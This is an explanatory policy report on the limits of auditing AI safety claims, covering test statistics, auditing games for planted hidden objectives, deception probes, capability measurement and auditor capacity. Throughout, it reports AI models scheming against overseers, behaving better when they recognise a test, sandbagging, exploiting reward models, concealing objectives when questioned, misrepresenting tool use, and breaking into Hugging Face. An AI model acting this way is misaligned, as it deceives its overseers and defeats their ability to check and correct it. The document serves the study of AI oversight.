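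The same arithmetic applies in nuclear safety. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station had a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). At that confidence level, the rule's 3 becomes 4.6, which gives about 46,000. A reactor's protection system has to act only occasionally, but a popular chatbot would reach 10,000 uses within minutes.

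Existing AI tests are far smaller. Kaur examined eight widely used suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. A clean run on that suite, meaning one with no failures, bounds the failure rate at 0.14%. A clean run on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, bounds it at 0.57%. Such tests are still useful for common failures. If an auditor wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 clean prompts lower the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, they lower the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Negative results are therefore weak evidence mainly about rare events, which include the catastrophic ones.

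The number of trials needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means half that, the regulator needs 915 trials without a failure. If "unsafe" means a rate of one in 10,000 and "acceptable" is still half the unsafe rate, the regulator needs about 92,000.

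A failure in testing doesn't necessarily settle a claim about a rate either. It disproves "this never happens" but not "this happens less than once in 1,000 uses". As *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out for software in general, an estimated failure rate of 0.3% doesn't show how confident we can be that the true rate exceeds 0.1%. For instance, three failures in 1,000 trials are consistent with any true rate from about 0.06% to 0.9%.

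### What the trials have to be like

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test suites often contain many variations on one prompt. A model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 prompts count as about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

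The auditor must also say what counts as a trial, a prompt or a single response. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude 2, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the missing per-response rate is the figure that matters most to them. The auditor must also define failure, because a stricter grader will find a higher failure rate in the same transcripts.

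Even the choice of formula can change the result. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, uses Hoeffding's inequality, a very general bound that tends to overstate the failure rate. For 1,000 clean trials, it gives an upper bound of about 3.9%, thirteen times the figure from the rule of three. If a law requires "95% confidence" without specifying a method, one auditor could therefore fail a model that another passes on the same evidence. Under any method, there is still some chance that the true rate is above the certified limit, and the proposal says that regulators must explicitly accept that risk.

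Researchers are trying to get more out of limited testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad response, then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added queries. By extending the trend, they could forecast behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecast is not guaranteed, because it depends on the trend continuing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses failures that nobody thought to list. Its method bounds the probability that the next input will produce a type of failure not yet seen, so testers can stop once that probability is low enough. In its simplest form, the method assumes that all inputs come independently from the same source.

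The test prompts have to resemble real use. A clean test bounds the failure rate only on the kind of prompts it contains. It sets no limit on failures in use without a further argument connecting those prompts to what users will type. Kaur compared two standard suites with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts were much more like each other than like the queries. The comparison covered only ordinary users, so the suites might still be close to what attackers type.

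OpenAI has tried to close this gap by replaying real conversations. Its researchers take recent chats, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and checked the forecasts against real traffic. Across several models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, although they did better on behaviours whose frequency changed substantially.

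The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so running more trials in the same simulation would not have corrected it.

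OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service with 10 million messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 50 times a day. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

Outside auditors are at a further disadvantage because they do not have the company's chats. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The results were still informative, and a law giving auditors access to recent conversations could remove this disadvantage.

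### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If it doesn't, a larger sample won't help. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Its failure rate in testing is then a hundredth of its rate in use, so 1,000 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate in use of about 30%. If it recognises every test, the trials put no upper limit on its failure rate in use.

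Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between a behaviour's rate in testing and its rate in real use the "evaluation differential". In their worked example, a model schemes against its overseers in 5% of tests, and the safety claim is that it schemes in no more than 10% of real uses. If testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, so the claim is false even though the test appears to confirm it.

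The damage depends on the kind of claim. A model that does something dangerous in a test is capable of it, whether or not it detected the test. An estimate of how often it will do so in ordinary use becomes less reliable, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be false. That claim can still be justified if the auditor has good reason to think the test provokes more failures than ordinary use, as a deliberately hostile test might.

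Models can recognise many tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The study shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it behaves differently as a result.

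Better evidence of a change in behaviour comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model's covert misbehaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. The model therefore behaved well in tests at least partly because it was aware of them. The experiment did not measure how the model behaved with real users.

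Some testers now check directly whether models recognise that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models working as research assistants will sabotage safety research, and measures how often they recognise the test. The developer of Beam, another model, compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

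Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors give a model the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and report the difference in its behavior. A single average across both settings would hide that difference, because a model that behaves well in every test and never in ordinary use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. If nobody can build a realistic version of the task, the auditor should record the claim as undetermined.

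### The audit gap

This problem is most severe for a claim that a model has no hidden objective, because a model with one might have a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. In Kaur's terms, the search finds nothing in either case, so finding nothing is no evidence either way.

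Seth and Sankarapu classify claims by whether behavioural tests can support them. They consider these tests sufficient to establish bounds on bias and robustness, and to show that a model has an ability. They consider the tests insufficient to show the absence of hidden objectives or deception, which they say requires evidence from inside the model. Researchers have had some success with such evidence in experiments, but Seth and Sankarapu do not think the methods are mature enough to settle these claims on their own. Their classification has no entry for the absence of a dangerous ability, although it lists limits on catastrophic abilities among the claims that behavioural tests cannot support.

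They then assess the "audit gap", the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a law accepts and the access independent auditors have. They collected 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and placed each on a five-step scale of access, adapted from Casper and colleagues' classification. They set auditors' current access at the highest level that organisations such as the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An instrument is rated green if auditors already have enough access, amber if better access arrangements could close the gap, and red if it would require access that auditors do not have at any scale.

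The inventory rates 16 instruments amber and three red, and leaves one, a United Nations resolution, unrated. Singapore's testing framework got the best rating, part green and part amber, because it mostly covers things that tests can measure. The inventory stops in early 2026, before Illinois passed its audit law. It also assumes that auditors have only voluntary access, which would change if a mandate gave them more.

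The ratings depend heavily on judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu partly acknowledge. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They mention four red ratings in the text, but their table contains three. They tried different ratings for the five most debatable amber cases and concluded that their overall finding held. This was their own check, however, and they invite others to repeat the coding.

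They also have a commercial interest. Both work at Lexsi Labs, technology company Aurionpro's research laboratory, which lists interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as a main field. siliconindia's *Aurionpro's Arya.ai Unveils AryaXAI to Enhance AI Transparency and Safety* identifies Sankarapu as chief executive of Arya.ai, another Aurionpro company, which offers tools for explaining AI decisions that are supposed to simplify compliance and audits. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that outside evaluators start using evidence from inside models, which could increase demand for this kind of work. Readers can check the argument about identical test records, but the commercial interest is a reason for more caution about the ratings and the remedy.

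Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot rather than a mandate, and want laws to separate claims that tests can settle from claims about hidden properties. If the pilot can't make the internal evidence reproducible, they think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to substantiate, which would come close to limiting audits to what auditors can verify.

Seth and Sankarapu's least convincing rating is for California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier models. They code its evidence as behavioural tests plus documents, as they do for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, yet they rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. By their account, SB 53 explicitly requires developers to publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They infer that such a report means little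 unless the developer can also show that its model has no hidden objectives, and they rate the law on that basis. The same provisions could also be read as a claim about procedure, that the company made its assessment and published it, which an auditor could largely settle from the company's records. A legislature can prevent this dispute by stating in the law which claim the auditor has to settle.

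## Finding out what auditors can verify now

Once a regulator has stated a claim precisely, it can test whether auditors can settle it by giving them models whose properties somebody else already knows and counting how often they get the answer right. The regulator can learn more this way than by asking people, because auditors who want the work have a reason to overstate their skill, and developers who dislike audits have a reason to understate it.

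### Testing the auditors

Suppose a regulator wants to know how well auditors can detect a hidden objective. It pays a laboratory to train 20 models with such an objective and 20 similar models without one. Auditors then try to tell which are which. The regulator runs this test four times with comparable auditors, changing what they may see and how much staff and time they have. The results below are invented.

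| What auditors may see | Team and time | Planted objectives found, out of 20 | Clean models wrongly accused, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 3 people, two weeks | 4 | 3 |
| Outputs only | 10 people, three months | 6 | 3 |
| Weights and training data | 3 people, two weeks | 11 | 2 |
| Weights and training data | 10 people, three months | 15 | 2 |

The comparison separates shortages of staff and time, access, and methods, which are easy to confuse. When auditors saw only outputs, adding people and time helped them find only two more objectives, so this regulator would waste most of its money if it hired staff without securing access. With more access but no extra people or time, auditors found seven more. The large team still missed five objectives with full access, which suggests a shortage of methods, though a bigger team might find those objectives. The last column records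 false alarms, which are needed to interpret the catch rate.

Forty models are too few for a precise answer. If auditors find 15 of 20 planted objectives, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. Finding 150 of 200 would narrow the range to about 68% to 81%. But examining even 40 models once would cost $12 million to $24 million if each audit cost as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for a first-level audit. Researchers therefore use smaller exercises or replace the human auditors with software.

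### Searching for a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known exercise, a blind auditing game, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

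Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They attacked the model with unusual prompts, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

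The result is encouraging about access, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how often auditors would catch a problem. Even if the three successes were independent, they would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. All the teams examined the same model, so the game is little guide to how they would have done on another. Only one team worked without the weights and the data, so its failure could partly reflect its members or bad luck.

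The winning teams had an unusual advantage because the training data contained the documents used to teach the model about the errors. An auditor who searched the data for odd material could find the explanation there. If an objective arose by accident in ordinary training, nobody would have written such documents.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers many more models. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked directly. Some models flatter users, some oppose AI regulation, and some are secretly loyal to a particular country. The auditor is an AI agent that chooses among a set of tools, so researchers can easily repeat an audit and change one tool at a time.

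The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which requires no access to its weights. In the blind auditing game, access to weights and data was decisive for human teams looking for one subtle objective. But varied prompts may help an automated auditor more than such access when it is looking for many kinds of behaviour. A regulator should therefore measure the value of access separately for each claim and not assume that deeper access always helps most.

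Audit success also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier for the agent to audit than models trained on demonstrations. Further training the models not to confess made the audits harder still. An average over all 56 models would therefore depend heavily on the mix of training methods.

*AuditBench* is better suited to comparing tools than to certifying an auditor. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so a regulator would have to add clean models to measure false alarms. The 56 models are also less informative than 56 unrelated ones, because each behaviour appears in four of them on average. If an auditor found the planted behaviour in all 56 and the results were independent, the true miss rate would be at most about 5%. With a correlation of 0.5 between models that share a behaviour, that limit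 would rise to about 13%.

A model that deliberately does badly on a test is said to be sandbagging, and an auditor who misses this will underestimate what the model can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Briefly training the models on the task, with only one correct example, restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

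That is less of a problem for an auditor who only wants to know how capable the model is. If the developer lets the auditor train a copy, the training reveals the ability whether or not the model was hiding it. The auditor may then be able to verify what the model can do, even though they can't verify whether it was hiding something.

### From planted properties to natural ones

A test with planted properties has a known right answer, unlike a real audit for hidden objectives. But the researchers choose what to plant, usually something they can describe in a sentence, and they check that it works. An objective that emerged in ordinary training might be vaguer, or appear only in situations that nobody had thought to create. Auditors in a test also know that there is probably something to find, so they keep looking after a dozen failed attempts, when they might reasonably stop in a real audit.

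These differences suggest that success rates on planted objectives are too optimistic, but the rates could instead be too pessimistic. Some models in *AuditBench* were trained not to confess, and a model with a natural hidden objective might not have had such training. Nobody knows how often natural hidden objectives occur or what they look like, so nobody can say how closely planted ones resemble them. The training method had a large effect in *AuditBench*, which is a reason to expect differences between planted and natural objectives to matter.

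A failure in such a test is easier to interpret than a success. If auditors with a given set of tools regularly miss a simple planted objective, a regulator has good reason not to rely on their finding that a commercial model has no hidden objectives. Catching 90% of planted objectives shows only that the tools work on some hidden objectives. The regulator could make that figure more informative by having several laboratories plant properties in different ways and keep their methods secret from the auditors, because a tool that worked only on one laboratory's models would then do badly.

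### Reading deception from a model's internals

Researchers also look for signs of deception in a model's activations using a probe, which is a simple classifier. They train the probe on activations from honest and dishonest answers to tell the two apart, then apply it to new answers.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. They trained the probes on simple cases, such as answers the model gave when told to be honest or to lie, then tested them in more realistic situations, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

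Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million replies a day, and one in 10,000 is deceptive. The probe would catch nearly all of the 1,000 deceptive replies, but it would also flag about 100,000 honest ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. An auditor could still use it to decide which transcripts to read first, because a flagged reply would be almost a hundred times as likely to be deceptive as an average one. But the probe would be much less useful for proving that deception is absent, because someone would have to investigate and dismiss about 100,000 false alarms every day.

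Probes also require white-box access, or at least that the developer run the auditor's probe on its own computers. The error rates were measured on lies that the researchers could recognise, and may not hold for kinds of deception unlike the training examples. An auditor cannot check whether they hold without known examples of those kinds.

### Abilities that outgrow the tests

Even without deception, auditors may be unable to measure an ability because a model has become too good for the test. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has had this problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It then fits a curve for each model that relates task length to the chance of success, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.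 The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The method needs tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly every task, the results don't show how hard a task must be for the model to fail half the time. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that by April the estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

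Whether auditors can verify a claim about an ability depends partly on where the legislature sets the threshold. With a range this wide, an auditor could say with some confidence that a law for models with a time horizon above four hours covered this one, because the whole range is higher. The auditor could not say whether the law covered it if the threshold were 20 hours.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a test with room for a fourfold improvement would be out of date in a little over seven months. Writing long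 tasks and paying skilled people to attempt them also takes time, so testers have to work quickly just to maintain their present ability to measure.

The unit of measurement is another difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who used hours in a statute would need to know that the scale is uneven.

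Tasks without checkable answers are harder still to score. The November update included some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the results and considered none of them useful. *AuditBench* shows that software can run an audit, but this result suggests that regulators short of experts can't yet leave test design to AI.

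Evaluators acknowledge these limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a product built around it and then to several AI agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation. Models also increasingly recognise tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor.

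### What the auditor sees and what the public sees

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows that a company can give outsiders extensive access even though little of what they see may reach the public. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August the company reported that it did not believe it had reached that threshold. It invited METR to check that conclusion.

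METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its researchers interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing use, as well as the results of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Their best estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

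This finding depended heavily on access. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. An auditor with only such polls could have been badly wrong. METR's figure was also higher than the 1.7 the company had already published, because METR had included models that were not yet public.

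But access did not remove the uncertainty. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, notes that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, which is still just under two. The margins were so wide, though, that nobody could say whether the true figure was above or below two, and more documents would not necessarily have helped. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. They still lacked the methods to do so after the company had supplied most of the access.

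The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

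Redaction makes it harder for other experts to find mistakes. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the published test scores fit a speed-up of only 1.4 times, if an unusually large training run gave one of the models a one-off jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR's main reasons for its conclusion were ones that readers could not see. Shlegeris may well be right, but Ord cannot test those reasons, and readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

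A regulator measuring verification capacity should record both what the auditor could examine and what the auditor could publish, because a company can give an auditor broad access and still restrict publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. Each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. Where trade secrets really do prevent publication, a government could have a second group of experts read the full report.

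Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed this and said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, an auditor who relies on interviews would learn less from employees who are afraid.

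When auditors get access also matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a model's public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. Some evaluators want to test models during training instead of just before release. A company might use a model internally for weeks before an auditor first sees it.

### Staff and money

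The organisations doing this work are small, but their funding has grown quickly. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field was not yet robust enough.

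Demand is growing as well. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six American companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Mandates will add to the work. At around $1 million for a months-long audit, METR's new funding commitments would pay for about 70 audits, probably far more than its staff of fewer than 50 could carry out in a year alongside their research. For METR, at least, trained people now look scarcer than money. Even before the pledges, METR warned on its time-horizon page that its limited capacity meant it might measure some models late and skip others.

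Auditors may still lack the money for some tests. One evaluator told Axios that testing whether a model can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws would require buying information about them on the exploit market. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. For a test that uses 20, the flaws alone would cost $1 million to $2 million. An auditor who can't afford this could use flaws that are already public, but those may be in the model's training data.

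Who pays an auditor affects how far outsiders can trust the result. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. METR also took no payment from OpenAI when two METR employees and a contractor investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying directly for staff from Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, to work inside the company and test its safeguards. Anthropic has said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, and acknowledged that standards for such evaluators' access and reporting were still missing.

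These facts don't show how many audits the field could perform, but a regulator could find out by asking each organisation how many people it has who are qualified to check each kind of claim, how long its last comparable audit took, and which companies conflicts of interest would prevent it from auditing. A total head count would overstate capacity because an expert in software security may not know how to judge a test on biological weapons.

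### What each level of assurance would take

Brundage and colleagues combine methods, access and resources in their four AI Assurance Levels. The levels exist mainly because an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. A developer usually has many versions of its models, including internal ones with fewer restrictions than the public product. A small change to a filter or a new connection to outside tools can make a tested system behave differently. Combining safe parts can create new dangers, and strong security around a public product does little good if thieves can reach the model's weights another way. Each higher level removes more of these errors and relies less on the company's own statements.

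| Level | Methods | Access | People and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Standard tests for dangerous abilities; short attempts to get past safeguards | Outputs of several versions, with filters switched on or off; some documents | One organisation or a small team |
| 2, moderate | Repeating a sample of the company's own tests; confirming that the audited model is the one in use | Part of the model's internals; logs, incident records and interviews | Accredited auditors, with specialists for fields such as biology |
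| 3, high | Continuous monitoring; reliable records of all major computing use | All models, and any system, process or decision the auditor asks about | Several accredited auditors over years, with payment from someone other than the company |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware itself | Short-notice inspections of buildings and interviews with staff | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement |

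At the first level the auditor takes the company's account largely on trust. Some other fields would not call this an audit, but Brundage and colleagues include it because it provides more evidence than self-assessment and because early pilots have taken place. At the second level the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, which includes checking most or all of the company's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

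METR's assessment of Anthropic had several features of a second-level audit. It lasted 11 weeks and drew on interviews, computing records and the results of internal models. But it covered only how fast AI was accelerating research, not the company's safety practices as a whole. Anthropic's willingness to grant this access is some evidence that a mandate for second-level audits could work, but it doesn't show that there are enough auditors to do the same at every frontier developer.

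Brundage and colleagues describe the third level as at least very difficult and the fourth as infeasible at present, for both technical and organisational reasons. One technical obstacle is that, to rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for nearly all of a company's computing power and know that nobody has altered the records. They consider this hard to do well and expect auditors at the lower levels to take companies' claims about secret training runs on trust. Another obstacle is giving auditors secure access. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an outsider test a model while protecting both the model and the test, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

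The fourth level would also need software mathematically proven to record events correctly, and inspectors would take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. A single unguarded route around the monitoring could defeat all these safeguards.

The third level also requires accredited auditors, an oversight body that receives their unredacted reports, and fees that don't come from the company under audit. A government could put these organisational arrangements in place without any scientific advance. Auditors would also have to agree on which changes to a model are large enough to invalidate an earlier conclusion. Accountants have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors have not yet agreed on an equivalent.

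A high assurance level would not settle every claim about a model. The two upper levels are designed chiefly to catch a company that conceals something, but an honest company can be unaware that its model has a hidden objective. Better records and more inspectors can expose a lie, but they won't reveal a hidden objective if no existing method can detect it. Brundage and colleagues include extensive research on models' internals at the third level, but they list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the errors that could remain.

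## Telling a temporary limit from a principled one

Auditors may be unable to verify a claim today because of a temporary limit, which money, access, staff, standards or better methods could remove. Or the limit may be principled, meaning that no amount of spending would remove it, because a mathematical proof rules out verification, a definition is missing, or people disagree about values. A legislature can fund research to remove a temporary limit, or wait for others to do so. If the limit is principled, the legislature has to ask for a different claim.

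Four questions help distinguish a temporary limit from a principled one. Would more money, staff or access remove the limit? If a proof seems to rule that out, do its assumptions hold for the system being audited? Is the property defined precisely enough to check? Could the law require the developer to build the system so that auditors can check it? The answers often depend on the kind of evidence the auditor has. For example, an auditor who watched the company train a model may be able to verify a claim that can't be verified by examining the finished model.

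### Would more money, staff or access help?

Seth and Sankarapu point out that Apollo Research's experiments with deception probes required access to weights, activations and held-back test examples, which current law does not give independent auditors. This limit is temporary, because a legislature can order companies to grant access.

Their proposed pilot would show what auditors need besides access. To support a claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, the developer would supply a probe that predicts when the model will treat a request as one to refuse, an experiment that disables parts of the model to find out which ones its refusals depend on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The auditor would repeat all three in a secure enclave, hardware that runs a model while keeping its weights, or parameters, sealed. Seth and Sankarapu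 consider probes and smaller experiments feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Current enclaves cannot run full experiments on models with 405 billion or more parameters without prohibitive overhead, but better hardware could remove this limit too.

Seth and Sankarapu nevertheless call the audit gap structural rather than transient, partly because institutions have changed direction. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious efforts to reverse-engineer models. But these are decisions about priorities that governments and companies can reverse, so they do not make a limit principled. Seth and Sankarapu also argue that a model hiding an objective produces the same test results as a model without one, which is harder to answer. Spending more on output tests would not distinguish the two models, though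 evidence from inside the model might.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Guha and colleagues note that researchers heavily dispute whether anyone can reliably watermark AI-written text by hiding a signal in it that identifies its origin. Further research could settle that dispute either way, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the limit is principled. An impossibility proof is much stronger evidence, but only where its assumptions hold.

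Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no single procedure can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as never deleting a file. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written.

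No safety checker can be right about every program. If one existed, you could take any program and write a new one that runs the original in isolation and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe only if the original eventually finishes, so the checker would tell you whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Turing's theorem to AI and concludes that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned.

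An auditor, however, has to check a particular model. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why the theorem leaves this possible. For example, a program might keep an account balance that starts at zero, accept any deposit, and allow a withdrawal only if the balance covers it. An auditor can prove that the balance never becomes negative by showing that it isn't negative at the start and that no deposit or permitted withdrawal can make it negative. These checks cover every sequence of transactions, however long, without running any of them. A property that every step preserves is called an invariant, and proofs about real software often depend on finding one.

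An auditor can also refuse to certify any program that comes without a proof. This would reject some safe programs, but it would not pass an unsafe one if the proofs were sound. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, though Kang and Kim point out that there are far too many to examine one by one.

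Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues the opposite for a general AI that can rewrite its own code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone might verify a fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The paper adds that having a second AI supervise the first would not solve the problem, because any supervisor capable of the job would be just as hard to verify.

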